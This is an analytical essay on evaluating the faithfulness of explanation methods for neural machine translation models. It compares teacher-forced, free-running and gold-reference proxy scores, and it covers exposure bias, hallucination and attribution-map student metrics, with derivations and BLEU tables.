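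The gradient norm varies a little more across the three conditions. It trails prediction difference by 0.67 nats under teacher forcing, 0.56 in free running and 0.59 with gold labels. Without confidence intervals, it is hard to say whether those differences are real.

The weighted gradient is the exception. It is 3.08 nats behind prediction difference under teacher forcing but only 2.26 behind with gold labels. This change of 0.82 nats is larger than the gap between prediction difference and gradient norm (0.67 nats) or between gradient norm and attention (0.25 nats), so changing the labels can shift one method relative to another by enough to reverse a ranking. The order stayed the same in this experiment because the weighted gradient was so far behind under teacher forcing.

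### Where the gold penalty comes from

The mismatch that Li and colleagues blame is limited, because the teacher-forced and gold-reference tests use the same prefixes. If the explanation method explains the same token in both tests, it selects the same words, and the proxy computes the same probabilities. The tests can then differ only in the label, and only where the reference word isn't the explained model's top prediction.

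Let $d$ be the share of positions where the two words differ. Let $A$ be the proxy's average loss at the positions where they agree. At the positions where they differ, let $B$ be its average loss on the reference word and $C$ its average loss on the explained model's word. Then

$$L_{\text{teacher-forced}} = (1-d)A + dC$$

$$L_{\text{gold}} = (1-d)A + dB$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

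$$L_{\text{gold}} - L_{\text{teacher-forced}} = d(B - C)$$

Positions where the model and the reference agree cancel, so $B - C$ is the fraction of positions where they disagree, multiplied by the average of $\ln\left(Q(\text{model's word})/Q(\text{reference word})\right)$ over those positions. This log ratio measures how strongly the proxy favours the model's word over the reference word.

If the model's top prediction for the earlier reference, "We should comply with the rule", differs only at the third word, where it is "abide", then $d$ is 1/6, leaving out the end marker. If the proxy gives "abide" a probability of 0.30 and "comply" 0.05, then $B - C = \ln 6 \approx 1.79$. Gold labels then raise the sentence's average loss by 0.30 nats and its perplexity by about 35%, entirely because of "comply", which is a perfectly good word here.

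We need $d$ for the translation model to work backwards from the measured penalties, but Li and colleagues don't report it. Other researchers have measured the equivalent for larger models. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, define accuracy as the fraction of positions where the most probable word, given the true previous words, is the reference word. This accuracy equals $1 - d$, but they report it only for separate bands of model confidence.

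In *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020) measured overall accuracy by freezing a trained six-layer Transformer, supplying reference prefixes and checking how often each layer's output predicted the correct next word. The last decoder layer was correct 70.8% of the time on English–German and 67.1% on Czech–English, so $d$ was about 0.29 and 0.33. They put an extra trained projection between the layer and the output classifier, so these figures are close to the model's own accuracy but may not match it exactly.

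The closest match in language is a six-layer German–English Transformer in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019). The model ranked the reference word first in about two thirds of contexts, which again makes $d$ about 0.33, but the prefixes may not all have come from the reference.

Li and colleagues' model was smaller than these and learned from less data, so it probably disagreed with the reference somewhat more often. On the other hand, its vocabulary was also small, which means it split more words into pieces, and the later pieces of a word tend to be easy to predict. A value of $d = 0.35$ seems reasonable, but it is an assumption. It gives

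$$B - C = \frac{1.44}{0.35} \approx 4.1 \text{ nats for prediction difference}$$

$$B - C = \frac{0.63}{0.35} \approx 1.8 \text{ nats for weighted gradient}$$

With the words that prediction difference selected, the proxy gave the model's choice about 60 times as much probability as the reference word at the positions where they differed. With the weighted gradient's words, the ratio was about 6. The logarithms of these ratios would be 5.0 and 2.2 nats if $d$ were 0.29, and 3.6 and 1.6 nats if it were 0.40. The comparison between the methods does not depend on the value assumed for $d$, because $d$ is a property of the translation model and the references and is therefore the same for every explanation method. $B - C$ is 2.3 times as large for prediction difference as for the weighted gradient.

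The formula also bounds $B$. Losses can't be negative, so for prediction difference, $C$ is at most 1.70/0.35, or 4.9 nats, and $B$ is between 4.1 and 9.0. Even if $B$ is 4.1, the geometric mean of the probabilities the proxy gave the reference word at these positions is below 0.02.

Part of the reason is that many of these reference words were unlikely in the first place. Choshen and colleagues found that in about half of the contexts where their model did not rank the reference word first, it did not rank it in the top three either. A proxy trained to imitate such a model is unlikely to predict the reference word.

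The other part comes from the proxy's training labels, which don't distinguish a near tie from a confident choice. Li and Lu (2021), in *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation*, give an example in which a conventionally trained model translated "The birth rate continues to decline" into German. Two verbs were equally good in the third position. The model gave *geht*, which begins the phrase *geht weiter zurück*, a probability of about 0.35, and *sinkt* about 0.24. A proxy trained on the top prediction would receive only *geht* as the label, with no indication that *sinkt* was close behind. If the same preference recurred across the corpus, the proxy would learn to favour *geht* far more strongly than the translation model does, and would do worse wherever the reference has *sinkt*.

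All of this assumes that the methods explained the model's top prediction in the gold-reference test, which Li and colleagues do not confirm. Attention weights are the same whichever token is explained, so attention's penalty of 1.42 nats must come from the labels alone.

For the other three methods, an evaluator who explained the reference word instead would get a different selection at the disagreeing positions. The formula would still hold, with $B$ measured on the new selection. The penalty should then be smaller, since the selected words would be the ones that support the reference word. Prediction difference has a slightly larger penalty than attention, and gradient norm has a slightly smaller one, so there is no sign of a consistent advantage. This is weak evidence that Li and colleagues explained the top prediction throughout.

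### Why a weak explanation loses less

The weighted gradient has the smallest gold penalty because its proxy was the worst at predicting the model's word, so it couldn't favour that word over the reference word by much. The words this method selects carry little information about the model's choice, and under teacher forcing the proxy gave that choice a geometric mean probability of only 0.008.

Suppose, for example, that a method selected the same two words for every sentence. The proxy could then learn only how often the model predicts each word overall. At a disagreeing position, it would favour the model's word only to the extent that this word is more common than the reference word. If the two were equally common, $B - C$ would be zero, so using gold labels would not lower this useless method's score.

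A large gold penalty is therefore partly a good sign, because it means the selected words let the proxy distinguish the explained model's choices from a human translator's, as a faithful explanation should. But the penalty can't serve as a fidelity score on its own. The three better methods have nearly the same penalty, between 1.37 and 1.44 nats, while their teacher-forced losses differ by up to 0.92. The proxy can also overstate the model's preferences, as with *geht* and *sinkt*, which inflates the penalty without improving the explanation.

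By the same reasoning, the matching rankings are less reassuring than they look. If $d$ is about 0.35, then at 65% of positions the two tests have the same prefix, selected words and label, and therefore the same loss, so the gold ranking largely repeats the teacher-forced one. For attention to overtake prediction difference, its penalty would have to be 0.92 nats smaller, which would require $B - C$ to be 2.6 nats smaller at the remaining 35% of positions.

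### What a gold-label score measures

A teacher-forced score could in principle reach zero loss, because the context determines the explained model's top prediction and a perfect proxy given enough of that context could always predict it. The reference word can vary even when the context is the same, since translators can word a sentence differently. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) points out that a model observes only one or very few of the possible translations of a sentence. Some gold-label loss would therefore remain even with the entire context and an ideal proxy. Nobody knows how much, so an evaluator can't tell how far a gold score of 3.15 nats is from the best achievable score.

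Li and Lu treat reference words as noisy labels. They assume that when a well-trained model's top prediction differs from the reference word, the prediction is very likely a synonym or part of one. Their example is a sentence ending in "decline" where "drop" and "decrease" would do just as well. They use this assumption to design a training method and did not measure whether it holds, but their results show how much a score can depend on the choice of reference. They translated 500 English sentences into German and compared the output with ten further human translations, using BLEU, a 0–100 score for how many word sequences two texts share. The same conventionally trained model averaged 26.4 against one set of translations and 47.5 against another. BLEU scores whole translations, so these numbers don't convert into values of $d$, but changing the references would presumably change a gold-label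 fidelity score too.

Other disagreements are real mistakes by the explained model, like the Dutch *zijn* ("his") in place of *haar* ("her"). Kumar and Sarawagi found that the end-of-sentence marker is a common source of such mistakes. When one of their English–German models predicted this marker with a confidence of 0.90 to 0.95, the reference ended there only 60% of the time. A faithful explanation of a premature ending should point to the words that made the model stop. With gold labels, however, the proxy has to use those words to predict how the sentence continues.

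High confidence does not prevent disagreement between the model and the label in general, either. In an English–Vietnamese model that Kumar and Sarawagi tested, predictions in the top confidence band had an average confidence of 0.98 but an accuracy of 0.82. If these predictions were explained, the label would contradict the model in nearly one case in five.

So a gold-label score mixes the quality of the explanation with the model's errors and the translator's word choices, and these cannot be separated from the score alone. A synonym and a serious mistranslation both count as disagreements and lower the apparent fidelity of an explanation that may have described the model correctly.

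When a proxy has learned the model's own predictions, a better explanation can even get a worse gold score. Suppose that the proxy gives the explained model's word the same probability $q$ at every position, and that $d$ is 0.35. At the disagreeing positions, the reference word can then have a probability of at most $1 - q$. The best possible gold perplexity follows from

$$L_{\text{gold}} \geq -0.65 \ln q - 0.35 \ln(1-q)$$

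| Probability of the model's word | Teacher-forced perplexity | Best possible gold perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.54 | 1.91 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 2.40 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 5.04 |
| 0.999 | 1.001 | 11.2 |

Past $q = 0.65$, the better the proxy predicts the explained model, the worse its best achievable gold score becomes. The optimum is where the proxy's confidence in the model equals the rate at which the model matches the reference. A real proxy's confidence would vary by position, so the turning point would be less sharp, but the two goals would still conflict.

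The proxies in the 2020 experiment were far from this point. The best one gave the model's word a geometric mean probability of 0.18. At that level, a better selection of words improves both scores because it improves the predictions at the many agreeing positions. This may be why the gold ranking agreed with the teacher-forced one, so the result gives little reason to expect the same agreement with stronger proxies or larger selections.

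The same distinction arises in knowledge distillation, where a student model learns to imitate another model. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) separates fidelity, how well the student matches the other model's predictions, from generalisation, how well it predicts unseen data. In its experiments with image classifiers, students often made quite different predictions from the model they imitated, even when they had the capacity to match it. When both models were of the same kind, lower fidelity could come with better generalisation. But when the imitated model was much more accurate than the student, as with a large ensemble, higher fidelity improved generalisation. A proxy that receives two words from a sentence is in a similar position, since it is much weaker than the translation model it imitates.

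*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) later found the same separation in language models, reporting only weak correlations between how well a student performed and how closely its responses matched its teacher model's. In translation, a teacher-forced score corresponds to fidelity in this sense, and a gold-reference score corresponds to generalisation.

Li and colleagues suggested training a proxy on gold labels as future work. Its gold-reference perplexity would very likely fall, because it would be tested on the kind of labels it was trained on. Nourbakhsh and colleagues later trained models on human references and on the explained model's own translations, though with a different kind of metric. Training on gold labels would remove the part of the penalty that comes from training on a different kind of label. The result would still not measure fidelity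 to the explained model, because the proxy would be learning which words help to predict a human translator's output.

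## Why free-running output is easier to predict, and when it is not

Li and colleagues suggested that their proxies did better on free-running data because a freely running model tends to produce common words. But a teacher-forced label is also the model's top prediction, so any preference for common words that comes from taking the top prediction affects both conditions. The suggestion explains the difference only if the model predicts common words more often after a model-written prefix than after a human-written one.

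Li and colleagues' results fit the label-frequency explanation poorly. A proxy that receives uninformative words has to rely on how common each label is overall, so a shift towards common labels ought to help it at least as much as the others. The weighted gradient's proxy is closest to this case, yet it improved the least, by 0.04 nats compared with 0.16 to 0.27 for the other three. The proxies could still benefit from common labels because they saw more training examples of them and may have learned them better. Counting how common the labels are in each condition would be an easy test, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

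### How machine translations differ from human ones

*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* compared word frequencies in human references with those in beam search and sampling outputs from an English–French model. Beam search produced too many frequent words and too few rare ones. Sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability, roughly matched the human frequencies except for extremely rare words. So the model had learned how common most words were, and the bias came mainly from searching for the most probable output.

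In a follow-up experiment, the researchers replaced every occurrence of ten words in the training text with one of two substitutes, using each substitute at a fixed rate. After retraining, sampled translations reproduced those rates, while beam search overused the more common substitute. Taking the top prediction should also overuse it, whether the model or a person wrote the prefix.

The shortage of rare words also depends on the amount of training data. In the band of rarest words, beam output fell short of the references by 0.4% for the English–French model, but by nearly 1.5% for an English–German model trained on about a hundredth of the data. Li and colleagues' German–English corpus was even smaller, so their model probably underused rare words at least as much.

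Machine translations also have simpler syntax and stay closer to the word order of the source. Burlot and Yvon (2019), in *Using Monolingual Data in Neural Machine Translation*, machine-translated French and German parliamentary text into English and compared the results with the human English versions. The machine versions were shorter on average, had simpler parse trees and used fewer rare words. Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, also found much less reordering in machine output, and they measured how consistently a text translates each source word:

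$$C = \frac{1}{|V_x|} \sum_{x \in V_x} H(y \mid x)$$

Here $V_x$ is the source vocabulary, $y$ is the target word aligned with the source word $x$, and $H$ is the entropy. $C$ is low if each source word nearly always gets the same translation. It resembles the conditional entropy in the ideal fidelity metric, but uses one aligned source word instead of the selected words. Text with a low $C$ should therefore be easier to predict for a proxy that receives one source word. The resemblance is loose because $C$ gives rare and common source words equal weight.

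In *How Does Distilled Data Complexity Impact the Quality and Confidence …*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021) calculated a similar average, which they call lexical diversity, and a score for word order. The table gives their figures below Burlot and Yvon's reordering figures.

| Measure | Languages | Human text | Machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering (lower is closer to the source order) | French–English | 0.048 | 0.018 |
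| Reordering (lower is closer to the source order) | German–English | 0.068 | 0.053 |
| Word-order score (higher is closer to the source order) | German–English | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Lexical diversity | German–English | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Burlot and Yvon also tested whether simpler word order makes text easier to learn from. They trained two English–French models, each on 10 million words of human translations. For the first model they chose sentences at random, and for the second they chose sentences by how closely they followed the source word order. The second model scored higher on both parliamentary text (33.5 BLEU vs. 32.1) and news (32.2 vs. 23.1).

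Much of this simplicity depends on how the evaluator decodes. For a single English–German model, Zhou and colleagues measured a $C$ of 1.90 with beam search and 1.96 with greedy decoding, but 3.62 with sampling. Sampled output should therefore be harder for a proxy to predict, so a free-running test that uses it might show no advantage over teacher forcing, or even a disadvantage. Li and colleagues found an improvement, which suggests they did not sample.

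All these studies compare complete human translations with complete machine translations, but the teacher-forced condition combines human prefixes with labels chosen by the model. Its prefixes may therefore matter more than the frequency of its labels. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Josef Winkler "has been writing from the heart" for more than 30 years. The machine translates "from the heart" word for word as *aus dem Herzen*. The human translator used an idiom that means to write something off one's soul, with *schreibt sich* ("writes") near the start of the sentence and *von der Seele* ("off the soul") at the end. The word "heart" is nearly enough to predict *Herzen* after the machine's prefix, but after most of the human sentence, the model's next choice probably depends on several distant words. A proxy that receives one word from each side will miss some of them.

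### The explanation changes with the prefix

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much of each prediction comes from the source and how much from the prefix. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the score of the model's top prediction and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then the next layer down, until every input word has a share. Suppose neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and a neuron $i$ in the layer below has the value $x_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to it. Leaving out the bias term, neuron $i$ receives

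$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \, \frac{\max(0,\, x_i w_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\, x_k w_{kj})}$$

Only positive contributions count, and attention layers require an approximation. Each step divides up relevance without creating or losing any, so the total stays constant. Setting it to 1 gives, at every position $t$,

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

They trained a standard Transformer on a million English–French sentence pairs from WMT14 and averaged the shares over 1,000 test pairs. All the test pairs had the same source length and the same target length (for example, 20 and 23 tokens), so that positions were comparable across sentences. The prefixes came from the human reference, the model's own translation, or the reference for an unrelated sentence. They always explained the model's top prediction. Human and model prefixes therefore correspond to the teacher-forced and free-running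 conditions, except where beam search chose a word that was not the top prediction.

With its own prefixes, the model relied more on the source than with human prefixes, and relevance was concentrated on fewer source words. Voita and colleagues measured this concentration by the entropy of the source words' shares of relevance, which is zero if one word has all the relevance and about 1.61 nats if five words share it equally. They suggested that model-written text is easier, citing the same evidence on rare words, syntax and word order, but they did not test this separately.

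More concentrated relevance could explain Li and colleagues' result even if word frequency didn't change. If one source word accounts for most of the source's relevance, an evaluator who keeps only the best source word loses less information. Concentration would also explain why the weighted gradient gained so little, because it doesn't help a method that picks the wrong word. Voita and colleagues did not calculate fidelity scores, so this is an inference, and they used a different explanation method, language pair and model from Li and colleagues.

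If this explanation is right, a better free-running score doesn't show that the explanation method is more faithful. The model uses its input differently after different prefixes, so a faithful method should return different word scores, and some of those are easier to summarise in two words. The model's use of its input also changes within a sentence. Voita and colleagues found that the source contributes a smaller share as the translation gets longer, with a sharp drop at the end marker, whereas Li and colleagues' metric keeps equal numbers of source and prefix words at every position.

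Unrelated prefixes had the opposite effect. The source's share fell sharply at every position, even after a single unrelated token, and what remained was spread over many source words. The model was mostly continuing the prefix and making little use of the sentence it was supposed to translate. A model's own prefix is rarely that bad, but it can be when the input is unlike the training data.

### Domain shift and hallucination

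Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English models on medical text and tested them on medical text, legal text, IT text, film subtitles and the Koran. Two native German speakers judged the translations and counted one as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated in content to the source. The models hallucinated in 1–2% of medical sentences and 33–35% of the others. For a line from the Koran, "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" ("So do not listen to the deniers"), one model produced "Do not drive or use machines."

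To see why, Wang and Sennrich measured the probabilities that a model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On the unfamiliar domains, the correct translation was clearly more probable only at the first few positions. After that, the unrelated sentence was about as probable, so a hallucination, once started, could continue with almost no loss of probability. On medical text, the correct opening was much more probable, so hallucinations seldom started.

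They then continued training with minimum risk training, which uses the model's own translations instead of reference prefixes. The model samples several candidate translations $\tilde{y}$ of a source sentence $x$, and training lowers the expected error

$$\sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance from the reference $y$, here based on BLEU. Hallucinations on unfamiliar domains fell from 33–35% to 26–29%. For the better of the two baselines, BLEU on those domains rose from 11.2 to 12.0, but on medical text it was 58.9 before and 58.8 after. Exposure bias therefore seems to account for some of the hallucinations, and to matter little on familiar text. Most of the hallucinations remained, so it is either a partial cause or one that this training only partly removes.

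Voita and colleagues found a matching change inside the model. After minimum risk training, their English–French model relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source words, with both its own prefixes and unrelated ones. They read this as evidence that exposure bias makes models rely too much on the prefix. However, minimum risk training also changes what the model is rewarded for, which could have its own effect. In a second test, replacing 10% of the target words with random words during ordinary training also raised the source's share. This is weaker evidence because a model will naturally rely less on whichever input is noisy, and adding the same noise to the source did lower the source's share when the prefix was unrelated.

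Both studies measured the translation models, so the effect on fidelity scores has to be inferred. A hallucinating model should be harder to explain with one source word, because its source relevance is low and widely spread. The proxy may also receive word combinations that were absent from its training data. Suppose that, at the word "or" in "Do not drive or use machines", an explanation method selects *Ableugner* ("deniers") from the source and "drive" from the prefix. A proxy trained only on human prefixes is unlikely to have learned to associate the two, and if it gives weight to the source word, it will probably predict a word other than "or". Enough cases like this would make free-running output harder to predict than teacher-forced output.

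Hallucinated output can also be easy to predict. "Drive or use machines" is a stock phrase in medical leaflets, so a proxy trained on medical text might predict "or" from "drive" alone and ignore the source word. The proxy would then score well even though the translation is nonsense, and the score may be deserved, since the translation model may well have relied on "drive" too. The teacher-forced score would probably also get worse on unfamiliar text, because human prefixes there contain words that the translation model and the proxy have rarely or never seen. A reversal under domain shift is therefore plausible but not guaranteed. An evaluator would have to run both conditions on text from the new domain and report the hallucination rate alongside the scores.

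### Long outputs and the size of exposure bias

If errors build up as a model writes, the free-running advantage should shrink with length and might eventually reverse. How quickly they build up is disputed. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, compared a model's next-word probabilities with those of an oracle, a second model that stands in for the true distribution. Let $L_i^{\text{own}}$ be the average divergence between the two at step $i$ when the prefix is the model's own text, and $L_i^{\text{ref}}$ the same with a reference prefix. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Exposure Bias in Sentence-Level Grapheme-to-Phoneme (G2P) Transduction*, write the accumulated error up to length $l$ as

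$$\text{AccErr}(l) = l \times \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{l} L_i^{\text{own}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{l} L_i^{\text{ref}}}$$

With no exposure bias, the two sums are equal and the accumulated error is $l$. In the worst case it is $l^2$. If the average divergence over 100 tokens is 0.5 nats with reference prefixes and 0.8 with the model's own, the accumulated error is 160, which is 60% more than the 100 expected without exposure bias.

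Arora and colleagues applied this to the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters), using a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as the oracle. The model continued 20,000 openings of 50 tokens each, up to a total length of 512. The accumulated error grew nearly quadratically and exceeded the minimum by 61% for greedy decoding, 70% for beam search and 39% for sampling. Even the beam search error, at 1.7 times the minimum, was far below the upper bound, which for 400 tokens is 400 times the minimum.

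He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found a much smaller effect in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They gave language models human-written or model-written prefixes and compared the continuations. Switching to human prefixes improved automatic quality scores by about 1% or less, and human ratings by about 1% for quality and 3% for consistency with the preceding text. The differences did not grow as the prefix lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Models also recovered from prefixes of shuffled words, and the quality of the continuation improved as they wrote more.

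In a test similar to Arora and colleagues' measure, He and colleagues trained a small model on text generated by a larger one, which served as the true distribution, and compared the divergence between the two models after each kind of prefix. It was 1–3% higher after model-written prefixes, far below the 39% excess Arora and colleagues found for sampling. Length probably accounts for much of the gap. Arora and colleagues found that the excess grows roughly in proportion to length, so if 39% is the figure for some 460 generated tokens, it would be about 5% over the first 60. He and colleagues also used bounded measures of divergence, whereas Arora and colleagues' measure has no upper limit and heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a word that the oracle expects.

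For translation, the smaller estimate seems the better guide, because most sentences are well under 60 words and the source sentence constrains the output. Schmidt also argued that exposure bias is a failure to generalise. That would explain why Wang and Sennrich found that reducing it helped on unfamiliar domains but not on familiar ones.

Longer sequence-to-sequence outputs are a harder case. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned ByT5-small, a model of about 300 million parameters, to convert written English into phonetic symbols one character at a time. Its error rate was 17.7% on texts of one to three sentences and 24.1% on texts of four or five. Mixing the model's own predictions into the training prefixes reduced these rates to 15.6% and 22.0%. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher error rate on longer texts to exposure bias, but their remedy left the gap between short and long texts at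 about 6.4 percentage points. They had trained the model on at most three sentences at a time, so the longer texts may have been difficult simply because of their length.

A long output full of errors can be easy for a proxy to predict. Yoon and colleagues show their baseline model repeating the same sentence well past the point where it should have stopped. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, greedy text had more excess error than sampled text and was far more repetitive, scoring 0.90 against 0.19 on a measure of repeated four-token sequences. Once a model is in a loop, the previous word often determines the next one, so a proxy that receives the previous word should predict the next very well. Free-running perplexity could therefore keep falling as the output gets worse.

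The estimates of accumulated error date from 2019 to 2023, and the largest model was ByT5-small, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current language models. Voita and colleagues give some reason to expect better behaviour from models trained on more data. As the training data grew from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs, their translation models relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source words.

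## Training and testing in the same condition

Li and colleagues used the same proxies in every condition. In March 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues instead trained separate models for two kinds of target, human references and the explained model's own translations.

Their metric also works differently. They train a student model that receives the whole source sentence, instead of a few selected words, and the explanation as an extra input. An explanation method scores well if its explanations help the student translate.

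### From attribution map to BLEU gain

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the explained model a source sentence and a target sentence, and compute a score for every pair of source and target tokens with the Inseq library. The result is an attribution map with one column per target token. It leaves out the prefix.
2. Train the student from scratch on source sentences, targets and maps, using teacher forcing. The maps modify its attention.
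3. On test sentences, give the student the source sentence and the map, and let it write a translation.
4. Compute the BLEU score of that translation against the target, and subtract the score of a student trained without maps.

The test is gold-reference when the targets are references, with the reference word as the explained token, and free-running when the targets are the explained model's translations. The study has no equivalent of the teacher-forced condition. Nourbakhsh and colleagues never tested a student on the kind of target it had not trained on, so they did not measure how much switching hurts performance.

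They used two explained models. Marian-MT has six encoder layers, six decoder layers and about 74 million parameters, and the student has the same architecture. mBART is a multilingual model with 610 million parameters. The eight explanation methods were:

| Method | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Saliency | The gradient of the output word's score with respect to the source word's embedding |
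| Input × gradient | The same gradient multiplied by the embedding |
| Layer gradient × activation | The same product, computed at the encoder's last layer |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged along a path from an empty input to the real one |
| GradientSHAP | Gradients averaged over random starting points and slightly noisy inputs |
| DeepLIFT | Differences from the network's response to a reference input, passed back layer by layer |
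| Attention | The decoder's attention to each source word, averaged over layers and heads |
| Value zeroing | The change in an output word's internal representation when zeros replace a source word's value vector |

The gradient-based methods return a vector for each word, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues used its length as the score, which discards the sign. Their input × gradient score therefore can't be negative, unlike the weighted gradient of Li and colleagues, which is computed from the same quantities. Input × gradient usually does about as well as saliency. This is consistent with the suspicion that the sign made the weighted gradient perform worse, though the two metrics also differ.

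Before using a map, Nourbakhsh and colleagues rescale every column so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1. They tried four ways of combining the rescaled map $M$ with the student's attention scores $A$, which a softmax turns into attention weights. The last column of the table follows from the softmax, where a score higher by 1 gives a weight $e \approx 2.7$ times as large.

| Operation | New scores | Largest effect of the map on the ratio of two weights |
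|---|---|---|
| Addition | $A + M$ | 2.7 times |
| Averaging | $(A + M)/2$ | 1.6 times |
| Replacement | $M$ | 2.7 times, with no contribution from $A$ |
| Multiplication | $A \odot M$ | No fixed limit, since the student can learn large values of $A$ |

As these limits would suggest, multiplication gave the highest BLEU almost everywhere and averaging usually gave the lowest. Multiplication is not quite the gate that Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe, which would suppress a connection when the map is near zero. A score of zero still produces a positive weight, and multiplying a negative score by zero raises the weight. Changing only four of the student's eight attention heads made little difference to the results.

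Most of the experiments apply the map in the encoder, where attention relates source words to other source words. The map relates source words to target words, so its axes do not match those of the encoder's attention. An entry that links "job" to the fifth target word therefore changes the attention between "job" and the fifth source word. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found it counterintuitive that this worked.

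They trained on 220,000 sentence pairs for each language pair, taking German–English and French–English from WMT14 and Arabic–English from United Nations documents. They used another 15,000 pairs from the same corpora for validation and testing.

### Gains on references and on generated translations

For German–English with Marian-MT, the student without maps scored 25.82 BLEU against references and 54.55 against the explained model's translations. The higher baseline is expected because machine translations are more regular than human ones. With attention maps and multiplication, the student scored 45.8 and 75.4. The gains over the baselines are nearly equal, at 20.0 and 20.9, although the raw scores alone make attention look far more faithful on generated targets.

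The table gives the gains for all eight methods with Marian-MT and multiplication. "Ref." stands for reference targets and "gen." for generated ones.

| Method | German, ref. | German, gen. | French, ref. | French, gen. | Arabic, ref. | Arabic, gen. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 20.0 | 20.9 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 25.6 | 22.2 |
| Value zeroing | 19.9 | 19.6 | 27.1 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 23.3 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 11.8 | 15.5 | 15.1 | 23.1 | 16.7 | 16.1 |
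| Integrated gradients | 9.6 | 12.8 | 13.1 | 22.5 | 13.4 | 13.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 8.3 | 11.8 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| Saliency | 8.0 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 20.1 | 13.4 | 13.3 |
| Input × gradient | 7.9 | 11.9 | 10.6 | 8.8 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| GradientSHAP | 3.3 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 7.2 |

Switching from references to generated targets raises the raw score by 26.1 BLEU on average over these 24 cases, but changes the gain by only 2.7. Most of the rise in raw scores occurs because generated targets are easier for any student, with or without a map, and subtracting the baseline removes that part.

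Equal gains need not mean equal help, though. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, note that a high baseline leaves less room for improvement, and they divide the gain by the room that is left. For BLEU this would be

$$\frac{\text{BLEU}_{\text{with map}} - \text{BLEU}_{\text{baseline}}}{100 - \text{BLEU}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

On German–English, attention maps close 27% of the remaining gap on references and 46% on generated targets. The two measures can also move in opposite directions, as with value zeroing on Arabic–English, where the gain falls from 27.9 to 23.3 while the share of the gap rises from 47% to 58%. But Mayne and colleagues designed their measure for accuracy, where 100% is a meaningful ceiling. A BLEU of 100 would require reproducing one particular human translation word for word, so dividing by the distance to 100 is not obviously fairer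 than using the plain gain.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the methods rank similarly on reference and generated targets, and the table supports this. The rank correlation between the two kinds of target is 0.93 for German and Arabic and 0.98 for French. Attention and value zeroing take the top two places in every column, and GradientSHAP is always last.

The score gaps between methods are much less stable. On French references, saliency, DeepLIFT and input × gradient are practically tied, with raw scores of 37.9, 37.7 and 37.6. On generated French–English targets, they score 73.4, 62.9 and 62.2. The rank correlation doesn't reflect this change because the three methods keep their order. With addition instead of multiplication, all three gain about 8.5 to 9 BLEU on references but only 0.2 or 0.3 on generated targets.

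Saliency's lead of more than ten points on French–English generated targets may be an accident of training rather than a real difference in fidelity that the references concealed. In German and Arabic, the same three methods stay within 0.3 BLEU of each other on generated targets. The French–English scores on generated targets also fall into two separate groups. Of the 32 combinations of method and operation, 11 score within 1.2 BLEU of the baseline, and the next lowest is more than 5 BLEU above it. It looks as if the student either learned to use the map in a given training run or did not. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show whether saliency's lead persists.

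The metric and the model being explained affect the ranking of explanation methods more than the choice of target does. Li and colleagues, who used trained proxies, always found that the gradient norm, which is closely related to saliency, ranked above attention. Here attention beats saliency by 12.0 BLEU on German references and 8.8 on generated targets. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested mBART only on references, and value zeroing ranked first throughout. Adding mBART's attention maps left the German–English student 1.1 BLEU below its baseline, probably because mBART's attention puts most of its weight on the last source token regardless of the target token.

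### What the map gives away

Computing one of these maps requires the target, but the student receives the map at test time. The number of columns reveals the target's length. Each column also shows which source words correspond to the token at that position, which reveals the word order and often narrows down the word.

The German test sentence "Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre" has the reference translation "I thought that would be the end of it". Without a map, the student wrote "I thought it was finished". With Marian-MT's value-zeroing map for the reference, it wrote "I thought this might be the end of it". The map moved the student towards the human wording, even though Marian-MT's own translation was "I thought it was over". When the target was Marian-MT's own translation, the student reproduced it exactly with the maps from four of the eight methods.

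The leak is different in kind for the two targets. Given a source sentence $x$, the information that a map $M$ adds about the target $y$ is

$$I(y; M \mid x) = H(y \mid x) - H(y \mid x, M)$$

where $H$ is entropy. A sentence has many acceptable human translations, so $H(y \mid x)$ is positive for references, and the map can supply facts about the translator's choices that no student could work out from the source. A model that decodes without random sampling always gives the same output for the same source. In that case $H(y \mid x)$ is zero, and the map adds nothing that an ideal student couldn't compute for itself. The actual students are far from ideal, as the baseline of 54.55 shows, so a map can still save them work that they are unable to do.

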